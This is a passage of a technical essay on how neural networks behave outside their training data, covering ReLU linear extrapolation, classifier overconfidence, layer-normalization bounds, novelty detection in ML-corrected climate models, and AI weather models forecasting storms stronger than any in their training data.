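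To change that, the developers could raise the penalty for wrongly allowing a request to more than 19, since $0.95 - 19\times 0.05 = 0$. The filter would then allow only requests that it considers less likely to be harmful than the average training request. This would add little work for the human reviewers if most harmless requests are obviously harmless, but a lot if many are ambiguous. Adding harmful examples until they make up half the training set would also work, because the average reward for allowing a request would be −1.5, but the filter would then overestimate the risk of ordinary requests.

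A steering module cannot abstain, but its developers can choose what it predicts. If they train it to output the whole steering angle, its default is the average angle, which is roughly straight ahead and therefore wrong in a bend. If they train it to correct an existing controller, its default lets that controller steer through the bend. Neither choice helps with an input like the noisy faces, which activates the learned features and moves the output away from its default.

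## Networks whose outputs keep growing with distance, and what layer normalization changes

The noisy photographs of faces kept their pixel values within a fixed range. When an input has no such limit, a network's output can keep moving away from the average as the input grows. ReLU networks nearly always do this, and theorems about them gave rise to the view that networks give extreme, confident answers far from their training data.

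### Straight lines beyond the data

For any input, each ReLU unit either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network computes one *affine* function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many on-off patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many regions with one affine function each.

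Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, apply this to an input $x$ multiplied by a growing number $t$, which moves it outward along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one for good, and from there the output changes at a constant rate as $t$ grows.

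Rocha and colleagues give the simple example of a network trained on $y=x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has slope 6 at the right-hand edge, and a ReLU network that continues this slope predicts $6x-9$. That gives 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$, and 591 instead of 10,000 at $x=100$. Both predictions are too low, but far above the mean training label of 3.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output along a ray quickly becomes close to a straight line, which the argument about rays alone doesn't establish. For infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, they prove that the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always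 explained more than 99% of the variation.

Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the same idealized networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input variable was always positive, always negative or constant in training. For example, if the steering correction needed is proportional to the crosswind, but the wind blew from the left on every training drive, the training data determine only half of the line. A ReLU network can change slope at zero, so its corrections for wind from the right may be badly wrong.

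Other activation functions behave differently. Rocha and colleagues fitted the same $x^2$ data with a sigmoid network, whose units level off in both directions. Its output also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both more than twice the highest training label. They also tried GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but a network usually contains units that grow in each direction, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks they trained grew without limit in both.

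### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. With two classes, only the gap $g$ between the logits matters, and the leading class gets probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. Suppose the gap along some ray is $0.5t$.

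| $t$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

If the system abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, it will abstain at $t=1$ and answer at $t=20$. If the training data lie near the origin, it should do the opposite. A standard way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all logits by a constant, the *temperature*. With a temperature of 10, the confidence still reaches 0.993, but at $t=100$ instead of $t=10$.

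Hein and colleagues prove the general result that, for almost every direction, the probability of one class tends to 100% as $t$ grows, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region where the ray ends up. They think normal training would very rarely violate this condition unless the output is constant in that region. The winning class is the one whose logit has the largest slope along the ray, even if no training example supports it.

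To measure how far inputs must be from the training data to cause overconfidence, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Many of the resulting pixels were brighter than an image file allows. When these values were cut back to the permitted range, over 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%, so the limits on pixel values give less protection than one might hope.

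On less extreme inputs, the same classifiers became less confident. The digit classifier's average confidence was 99% on real digits and 46% on smoothed noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the figures were 95% and 83%. These drops are in the direction that Kang and colleagues later described as reversion, and they occurred in networks that the theorem covers.

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a *radial basis function* network, each logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. The bumps vanish far from all of these inputs, much as in a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, and Hein and colleagues prove that every class then gets close to the same probability. That is the optimal constant solution only if the classes are equally common. A two-class harmful-request filter of this type would fall back to a 50% probability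 of harm, even if only 5% of its training examples were harmful.

### Remedies that add training data or an extra class

Developers could train the classifier to be unsure about strange inputs. Hein and colleagues did this by training it to give every class equal probability on noise images and, for each one, on the nearby image that made it most confident. Confidence on noise within the pixel range fell to about chance level on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on ordinary images didn't suffer. However, the network's outputs still grew linearly far from the data. The median factor by which an input had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Only the digit classifier became safe in practice, with a factor of about $3\times10^{15}$.

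Another idea is to add an extra class for "none of these" and train it on unrelated images. Its logit also grows linearly, so a regular class can still overtake it far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes the formula for this logit. The new logit is a sum of the squares of the network's final features, with positive weights, so it grows with $t^2$ while the others grow with $t$.

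The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the extra class can take a long time to overtake the regular classes. Suppose one regular class has logit $0.5t$, a second has logit 0, and the extra class has logit $0.01t^2$. At $t=10$ the logits are 5, 0 and 1, and the first class still gets a probability of 98%. The extra class catches up with the first only at $t=50$. Training on unrelated images is supposed to make this happen earlier.

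Rashid and colleagues tested inputs scaled by 10,000, using thresholds that 95% of familiar images pass. Standard networks accepted 99% to 100% of these inputs as familiar, and the squared version accepted none. An ordinary extra class was unreliable. On CIFAR-100, it accepted an average of 20% over five runs, with an error bar of ±20, as would happen if one run accepted everything and the other four rejected everything. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the ordinary and squared versions trained on CIFAR-10 did about equally well, wrongly accepting around 6%, compared with 51% for the standard network. The unrelated training images seem to account for most of the improvement near the data, and the squaring seems to matter only far away.

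### A ceiling from one normalization layer

Rescaling a layer's values with layer normalization removes the unlimited growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Their main tool is the *neural tangent kernel*,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x),\nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle,$$

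which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights $\theta$. In an infinitely wide network this kernel stays fixed during training. The trained network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, is then

$$E[f(x)] = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the $n$ training inputs, $K$ is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and $y$ lists the labels. This is the prediction of a Gaussian process with prior mean zero, so the behaviour far from the data depends on what the kernel does there.

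Without normalization, the kernel of a ReLU network grows in proportion to the length of the input $x$. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for some finite training sets, the average prediction then has no upper limit. Their proof uses training sets in which all the inputs point in broadly similar directions and at least one label is not zero.

With one normalization layer anywhere in a fully connected network, $\Theta(x,x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$. This is because doubling a large input doubles the effect that a weight before the normalization has on its own layer, but also doubles the spread by which the normalization divides, so the weight's effect on the output stays about the same.

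We can now bound the prediction using three inequalities. Let $M$ be the size of the largest label and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of $K$, which the theorem assumes is positive.

- Each entry of $k(x)$ is at most $C$ in size, because $|\Theta(x,x')|\le\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)\,\Theta(x',x')}$. The length of $k(x)$ is therefore at most $C\sqrt n$.
- Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda$.
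- The length of $y$ is at most $M\sqrt n$.

Multiplying these together gives

$$|E[f(x)]|\le \frac{nCM}{\lambda}.$$

Ziomek and colleagues print a different formula, $n\sqrt{CM/\lambda}$, which can't be right. Multiplying every label by 4 also multiplies the average prediction by 4, but it only doubles the printed bound. The bound fails for a single training example with label 4 if the network's kernel equals $C$ for every input paired with itself, as happens when normalization directly follows the first layer. Then $\lambda=C$ and the printed bound is 2, but the trained network predicts 4 at the training input. The proof takes square roots of $C$, $M$ and $1/\lambda$ where the standard inequalities have none.

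The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, because nothing in the corrected bound depends on $x$. A more careful argument even gives a tighter bound. The variance of a Gaussian process can't be negative, which implies $k(x)^\top K^{-1}k(x)\le C$, and it follows that

$$|E[f(x)]|\le M\sqrt{nC/\lambda}.$$

For the single example this is exactly 4.

Ziomek and colleagues overstate their result when they call it "a certificate of safety for critical tasks". With 10,000 training examples, $C=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, even the tighter bound is 1,000 times the largest label. A steering correction could therefore be 1,000 times the largest one in the training data and still satisfy the bound. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose. It also applies to an average over starting weights, so an individual network can exceed it.

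In a single finite network, layer normalization bounds the outputs because the normalized vector has a fixed length and the layers after it have fixed weights. With 512 values, that length is $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$ for any input. Rashid and colleagues conclude that layer normalization prevents a classifier's confidence from approaching 100% in the limit, while batch normalization, which bounds only the *training* logits, may not. But a bounded logit gap can still be large. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap can reach 22.6, which gives the less likely class a probability below one in a billion.

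The bound on a normalized network's output depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large even when the network fits the training data perfectly. They add large constants to a layer's values just before normalization. The constants dominate the spread of those values, so the layer divides by nearly the same number for every input, and later weights can undo the division. The network then behaves as if it had no normalization over as wide a range of inputs as we like. Any reassurance about normalized networks must therefore come from how gradient descent chooses the weights.

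### Proteins and faces

In small tests on a line, a parabola and a sine wave, Ziomek and colleagues found, as expected, that ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with at least one normalization layer soon levelled off. The position of the layer made little difference.

Ziomek and colleagues then used a dataset of 45,730 proteins, with nine physical and chemical measurements for each. They trained the networks to predict a measure of how far the atoms in a structure deviate from their reference positions. The training set contained proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the test set contained those with larger surface areas. They also tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean label of the test set.

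| Method | Similar proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the first hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalization before the second hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

XGBoost scored best on similar proteins but worst on the larger ones. The network without normalization made the most extreme predictions, and its errors grew fastest as surface area increased.

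These scores also show that the normalized networks did not revert to the average. A constant prediction can't have an $R^2$ above 0, so a score of 0.50 means the networks still used the measurements to tell large proteins apart. A bounded output doesn't explain the accuracy by itself, because XGBoost's tree-based predictions also level off beyond the training data, and this did not improve its accuracy.

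The second test was estimating age from photographs. The training faces came from people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the unfamiliar ones from people labelled "Others". Ziomek and colleagues placed small networks on top of a fixed, pretrained image network and repeated the training 250 times. All versions did about equally well on the familiar groups. On the unfamiliar group, $R^2$ was 0.47 with normalization before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalization before both. Normalization before the second layer alone did worse, and no normalization did worst. The unfamiliar faces are much closer to the training data than the inputs the theorems cover, so the result is better evidence that normalization is useful in practice than that the ceiling holds.

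Ziomek and colleagues accept that a bounded prediction can be wrong, for instance when the true relation keeps rising. The training data may not show whether it does. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves that once noise dominates, no test on data from the training range can tell apart functions such as the sine and a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A network that levels off near zero would be nearly right if the true function were the sine but very wrong if it were the polynomial.

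### When outputs grow and when they revert

Kang and colleagues found reversion in networks with and without layer normalization, so normalization alone can't explain why some networks revert and others grow. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions matters. In very high dimensions, they argue, most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the condition in their proof of unlimited growth rarely holds. They add that the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of modest length, which would make all predictions nearly the same.

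Neither argument fits raw images very well. Unless the developers subtract the average image first, pixel values are never negative, so two images can't point in opposite directions and usually point in rather similar ones. A kernel becomes flatter as the dimension grows if the input vector's length stays fixed, but an image with more pixels is also a longer vector.

The direction of the shift probably explains more. Suppose a network's output depends on one direction in a space of 3,072 pixel values, the size of a CIFAR image. A random shift of length 10 typically moves the input by only $10/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.18$ along that direction. With a single input variable, the whole shift is along the only direction there is. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes the related point that, for kernels, training has only a weak or ambiguous effect on inputs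 that probe feature directions missing from the training data.

Random shifts can still make the outputs grow if they are large enough. Rashid and colleagues also shifted images by 10,000 in random directions, which would move the input by about 180 along the one direction that matters. Their standard CIFAR-10 network classified 99.7% of these images as familiar.

The layer from the earlier discussion of fading signals computes $3\phi_1+0\,\phi_2+0.5$. Suppose its training inputs were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that the mean label is 0.5. A second version of the layer first rescales every input to length 1, a simplified kind of normalization. The two versions give the same outputs on all the training data.

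| Input | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (10, 0) | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 10) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 10) | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The inputs (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally far from the training data. Without rescaling, the output grows with distance in the direction of (10, 0), but equals the mean label at (0, 10). Rescaling stops the growth, but the output for (10, 0) is then 3.5, the highest label in the training set, so a bounded output need not equal the mean.

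The last two rows show drawbacks of adding normalization as a safety measure. At (1, 10), the useful signal has its usual strength, but a large irrelevant value dilutes it and pulls the output most of the way to the mean. At (0.1, 0), normalization scales a faint signal up to full strength. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input when the variance of the values is large. When the variance is small, as with the faint signal, normalization divides by a small number and amplifies the values. Real networks add biases before normalizing, which reduces this amplification.

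### Visible and plausible errors

Layer normalization may hide a failure if it replaces an absurd output with a believable one. In warning about plausible constants, Rocha and colleagues assume that divergence is easy to see, but that depends on the kind of module.

| Module | When the signal grows | When the output reverts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrector with no output limit | Huge correction, which a range check catches | Average correction, which looks ordinary |
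| Classifier with ten equally common classes | Almost 100% for one class, which looks like an easy case | About 10% for each class, which a confidence threshold catches |
| Monitor for rare events | Almost 0% or almost 100%, and the 0% looks ordinary | About the share of such events in the training data, which looks ordinary |

The warning holds for the corrector. The opposite is true for the ten-class classifier, because softmax turns a logit that keeps growing into near-total confidence, which looks reassuring. For the monitor, both failures can go unnoticed, although growing outputs do trigger an alarm in some directions.

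Even a corrector whose output grows with distance can give plausible but wrong corrections before the output is large enough to reject. Suppose the right steering correction on unfamiliar roads is 2 degrees, the network predicts $0.5t$ degrees at distance $t$ from its training data, and a range check rejects anything above 10 degrees. The check rejects nothing until $t=20$, by which point the error has reached 8 degrees. A corrector that had reverted to zero would always be off by 2 degrees and never trigger the check, but it would be safer over short periods. The comparison changes if small errors add up, or if the car spends most of its time on roads where the check would immediately reject the growing output.

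Comparing several networks may also fail to reveal a plausible error. Developers often train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement as a warning. Networks whose outputs keep growing with distance will often disagree far from the data, as the scattered air-quality predictions did, but networks that all revert to the same constant will agree. Rocha and colleagues report that groups of networks trained this way were confidently wrong on distant inputs in a test with a wave-like function. Methods based on distance from the training data did no better in that test, because they assigned the highest uncertainty to inputs whose answers a model with the right formula could have determined from the data.

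Ziomek and colleagues mention a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images and encounters a scene brighter than any in training. Without a limit, the voltage might jump and damage something at once. Layer normalization would probably prevent the jump, and so would a circuit that cuts off high voltages, but the arm could still move the wrong way at a normal speed. One advantage of the circuit is that engineers can record the network's output before the cut-off. An output of 400 volts is a clear sign that the network can't handle the scene, and a normalized network might never produce one.

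## Learned corrections in climate models and forecasts of record weather

A corrector can change its own future inputs. If a steering module turns the wheel too far, the next camera image may show a view of the road that no driver in the training data faced. Climate modellers can measure this feedback unusually well because they can run the same simulated year with and without a learned correction and compare both runs with a more detailed simulation.

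### Training a correction for a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into vertical columns and calculates how each one changes. If the columns are 200 km wide, the model can't represent individual thunderstorms and has to approximate their effects, which causes systematic errors. A model with a 3 km grid does much better but is too expensive for long simulations. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, train networks to make the coarse model behave more like the fine one. The state $x_i$ of column $i$ then changes at the rate

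$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(X,t) + g(x_i,q_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the coarse model's physics, which depends on the state $X$ of the whole atmosphere. The learned correction $g$ depends only on the column and on $q_i$, which contains the column's sunlight, surface height and latitude. The simulation advances in 15-minute steps, about 35,000 a year.

Sanford and colleagues got training labels by running the coarse model for a year while constantly nudging it toward the fine model's state. The label for each column is the nudge, $(x_{\text{fine}}-x)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is three hours. If a column is 0.3 K too warm, for example, the label is a cooling of 0.1 K per hour. One version of $g$ corrects temperature and humidity at 79 heights, and another also corrects the winds.

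The training loss is the mean absolute error, so the best constant output is the median nudge, not the mean. If four out of five nudges are 0 and the fifth is −2.5, the mean is −0.5 and the median is 0. A corrector that had fully reverted to its best constant output would then keep applying −0.5 if it was trained on squared error, but would apply no correction if it was trained on absolute error.

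The nudging also keeps the coarse model close to the fine one, so the training data contain few columns that have drifted far. In the test, the nudging stops and only the learned correction limits the drift. The fine simulation lasts one year, which serves for both training and comparison, so any unfamiliar columns in the test come from the corrected model's own drift and not from a new kind of year.

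### Switching the correction off

The model ran for the full year with corrections for temperature and humidity only. When Sanford and colleagues added wind corrections, it crashed after 38 days because temperatures high above the equator rose sharply. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with a similar set-up in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*. One of their simulations stayed stable for five years without wind corrections. With wind corrections, temperature errors grew quickly within the first seven days, and the model eventually became unstable.

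Sanford and colleagues solved the problem with a novelty detector that sets the correction to zero in unfamiliar columns. The simpler of the two detectors they compared, a bounding box, stores the lowest and highest training values at each height and flags a column if any value falls outside its range. It misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as the highest training temperature at one height and the lowest at the next.

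The other detector is a *one-class support vector machine*, which gives each column the score

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2),$$

where the $x_j$ are selected training columns and the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive. It flags a column whose score is below the lowest score in the training set. The exponential is the squared-exponential kernel again, so the score fades to zero far from the data, and the correction is then exactly zero. In effect, the detector forces the corrector to revert to a value that the designers chose.

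The table gives the error in each simulation's time-averaged temperature, rainfall and total water vapour, relative to the fine model.

| Correction and detector | Columns switched off | Temperature (K) | Rain (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| No winds, always on | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| No winds, support vector machine | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
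| Winds, always on (38 days only) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| Winds, bounding box | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| Winds, support vector machine on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Winds, support vector machine on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The best simulation used the learned correction only about half the time but beat both the uncorrected model and the always-corrected ones on every measure. When Sanford and colleagues varied the cutoff, the errors were lowest with the correction switched off in 40% to 60% of columns. But in the version without winds, which was already stable, the detector flagged only 2.5% of columns and made all three errors slightly larger.

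The bounding box prevented the crash but left the temperature error more than twice as large as with no correction. The correction seems to have been switched off too late, because equatorial columns were already too hot when they left the box. Switching it off stopped the heating but did not remove the excess heat. Nearly every equatorial column then stayed outside the box, so the network could not cool them. The better detector flagged the shift much earlier, and the excess heat never built up. A support vector machine with a smoother, more permissive boundary had the same problem as the box.

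An abrupt switch also creates sharp boundaries between neighbouring columns with and without a correction. Sanford and colleagues faded the correction out gradually instead, which smoothed the map of corrections but barely changed the errors.

### Reversion, growth or neither

Full reversion to the mean would have made the corrector nearly useless, but it probably wouldn't have caused the crash. Suppose the mean correction in training is −0.5 K and a corrector that has reverted applies it everywhere. Where the physics is 6 K too warm, the error falls only to 5.5 K, and where it is 3 K too cold, the error grows to 3.5 K. In general, a correction of −0.5 K reduces the squared error, from $e^2$ to $(e-0.5)^2$, only if the original error $e$ is above 0.25 K.

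In a simulation, the correction acts again at every step. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $e$ be the temperature error, let the physics damp it at rate $k$, and let the corrector add a constant $c$ plus a response $s$ times the error:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ke + c + se.$$

If the corrector has reverted, $s$ is zero and the error settles at $c/k$. With $k=0.1$ per day and $c=-0.5$ K per day, the model ends up 5 K too cold, a serious but stable error. If instead $c=0$ and $s=0.2$ per day, the corrector amplifies errors faster than the physics damps them, and an initial error of 0.5 K grows to about 22 K in 38 days.

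The crash looks more like the second case. Sanford and colleagues report that the tropics were already too warm before the final temperature spike, and that corrections are often most extreme in nearly unfamiliar columns rather than fading toward the edge of the data. A real atmosphere has many interacting variables, though, and a constant push might destabilize it in ways that one equation can't capture.

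The crash doesn't show that the corrections kept growing with distance from the training data either. Sanford and colleagues didn't measure that relationship, and corrections in the wrong direction are enough to cause a runaway, which can begin among fairly familiar columns. The corrections needn't be unusually large, because with no damping, a wrong correction of 1 K per day causes an error of 10 K after ten days.

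This makes limits on the output less useful in a feedback loop than elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues capped the temperature correction at 0.002 K per second, about three times the largest nudge in the training data. That cap still allows heating of 173 K per day, but a much tighter one would have blocked corrections that the training data contain.

### Letting a network estimate its own errors

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, tried to do without a separate novelty detector, which is extra work to build. Their network replaces the formula for convection, the rising and sinking of air in clouds, in the ICON climate model. They trained it on output from a different climate model, so its inputs in ICON were somewhat unfamiliar from the first time step. They used the Huber loss, which is squared error for small misses and absolute error for large ones.

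The network also predicts its own loss. Heuer and colleagues convert each column's predicted loss into a percentile of the predicted losses on held-out data from the original climate model. The simulation uses the network alone below a lower percentile limit, the conventional formula alone above an upper limit, and a mix of the two in between. With limits of 10 and 60, a column at the 35th percentile gets half of each.

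With these limits, the network's average share would have been 35% if the columns in ICON had resembled the held-out data, but it was 67%. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in the unfamiliar climate model than in the familiar one. One possible reason is that ICON had more dry, calm columns, where convection is easy to predict. But the predicted loss is also a learned output, and far from the data, training constrains it no better than it constrains the convection. Heuer and colleagues suspect that the network is overconfident in some regions, and they acknowledge that a separate detector might be more reliable on out-of-distribution inputs.

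In one-year simulations, the mixture's error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.387 mm per day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional formula and 0.600 for the network alone. Over twenty years, the errors were 0.380, 0.382 and 0.459 respectively, so the mixture's lead over the conventional formula almost disappeared. Heuer and colleagues chose the limits of 10 and 60 because they gave the lowest rainfall error in the one-year runs. Regression toward the mean would shrink such a lead in any new test, although the networks in the long runs were also trained differently.

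The new training was necessary because simulations with the original networks became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues added random noise to the inputs during training, an idea they took partly from Shen and Meinshausen's work on extrapolation. Simulations then ran for twenty years with either the mixture or the network alone. Input noise makes a network respond less steeply to small changes, which corresponds to a smaller $s$ in the equation above. It therefore addresses the cause of a runaway directly, whereas a confidence estimate helps only if it falls early enough.

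### Sea ice corrections

Larger corrections on unfamiliar inputs did appear in a study of sea ice. In *Advancing global sea ice prediction capabilities using a fully-coupled climate model*, Gregory, Bushuk and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a corrector that adds or removes ice. The first learned from a simulation with a prescribed atmosphere, which couldn't react to changes in the ice. The second learned from a simulation in which ice, ocean and atmosphere affected one another. The team then used both in year-long forecasts without holding the model near observations.

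From June to August, the first corrector removed ice in the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, with corrections more than twice as large as those in its training data. Thinner ice and open water let the ocean lose more heat to the winter air. The cooled surface water sank and warmer water rose to replace it, which slowed the growth of new ice. In spring, the dark open water absorbed more sunlight and melted more ice. By February, the simulated Antarctic had almost no sea ice.

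The second corrector cut the error in forecasts of the September ice extent by more than half, but it made the forecasts worse in the Antarctic summer. Its training simulation had too little summer ice around the whole continent, so the corrector learned to add ice. In the forecasts, the Ross Sea was too cold and already had too much ice, and the corrector added more. This is like applying the mean correction of −0.5 K to a model that is already 3 K too cold. Gregory and colleagues tested their explanation by nudging the sea surface temperature toward observations, and the summer forecasts improved.

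The second corrector's corrections still varied from place to place, so it had not necessarily reverted. A corrector can apply the usual correction for a season because it hasn't learned which inputs signal an exception.

Researchers had already applied a common remedy for feedback problems to both correctors by running the corrected model and adding the states it reached to the training data. The first corrector still failed. The added states presumably came from simulations with the same prescribed atmosphere, so they couldn't include the chain of events that melted the ice.

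Gregory and colleagues also looked at September 2023, when Antarctic sea ice had its lowest winter maximum on record. For forecasts made between March and May, the table compares 2023 with the average of the previous five years.

| | Overestimate, 2018–2022 (million km²) | Overestimate, 2023 (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 3.80 | 4.77 |
| With second corrector | 1.21 | 2.33 |
| Reduction | 2.59 | 2.44 |

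The corrector removed slightly less ice in the record year, when the model needed a larger reduction. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because unusual winds contributed to the record and could not have been forecast months earlier. The corrected forecasts were much better in both periods, but they were no better at predicting that a year would be exceptional.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

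Some AI weather models replace the physics altogether. They learn from decades of weather data to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then take that prediction as the next input. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one of these models, FourCastNet, can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

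Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the training data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every time at which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed as much data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

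The control version and a version trained on the full data both forecast the strong storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms followed the strengthening for about a day, but then its predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. All of its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 showed the storm weakening, so comparing them would have given no warning that they were wrong.

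In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe this as a model that "reverts to its learned distribution". This differs from reverting to the optimal constant solution, because a forecast of 982 hPa is still a dangerous storm, well below the ordinary sea-level pressure of about 1,013 hPa. The model stayed near the most extreme values it had seen, much as a decision tree keeps predicting its outermost value. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to diverge. The same model could therefore underestimate most of the strong storms and diverge on a few.

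The noise that Sun and colleagues added to the training inputs to keep forecasts stable, as Heuer and colleagues did, may have contributed. A network trained this way learns to treat some of its input as noise. If no training storm is below 988 hPa, the best guess for a noisy reading of 975 hPa is a storm of 988 hPa or weaker. The control version was trained with the same noise but also on real storms at 975 hPa, so noise alone can't explain the failure. It could explain why the model weakened storms instead of just failing to strengthen them.

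Training examples from other regions helped if they were similar enough. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without them in the North Atlantic. Each version predicted that Category 5 storms would strengthen in the region where its training data had no strong storms, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the version trained on the full data. According to the *SIAM News* article, later work found similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall in other AI models.

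By contrast, the training data for every version included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, and these didn't help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes work differently, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. The network's training data included pressures of 970 hPa, but not in tropical storms.

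That limits what a novelty detector could do here. A bounding box around global pressures would classify a Category 5 cyclone as familiar. A better detector might flag a storm that is already stronger than those in the training data when the forecast starts. It would have less evidence of novelty if the storm is still weak, because the initial state is familiar and the forecast stays within the range of the training data while the real storm leaves it. In the climate simulations, the corrected model itself moved into unfamiliar states, which the detector could flag.

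Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths.

### A pull toward the training climate

Models also underpredict when their training data is left intact, because the climate is warming. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared forecasts by FourCastNet and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, with the winter land temperatures of 2020 to 2025. The training data for both models centre on the late 1990s. In most cases the forecasts best matched the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

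The table gives the average errors in kelvin. Negative values are too cold.

| | Mean, 2 days ahead | Mean, 9 days ahead | Hottest 10%, 9 days ahead | Coldest 10%, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.91 | close to 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.34 | +0.12 |

Landsberg and Barnes think the models are worse at hot extremes because they were trained on fewer of them. The training data contain two to three times as many cold extremes as hot ones, where an extreme is a temperature as cold as the coldest tenth of recent temperatures or as hot as the hottest tenth.

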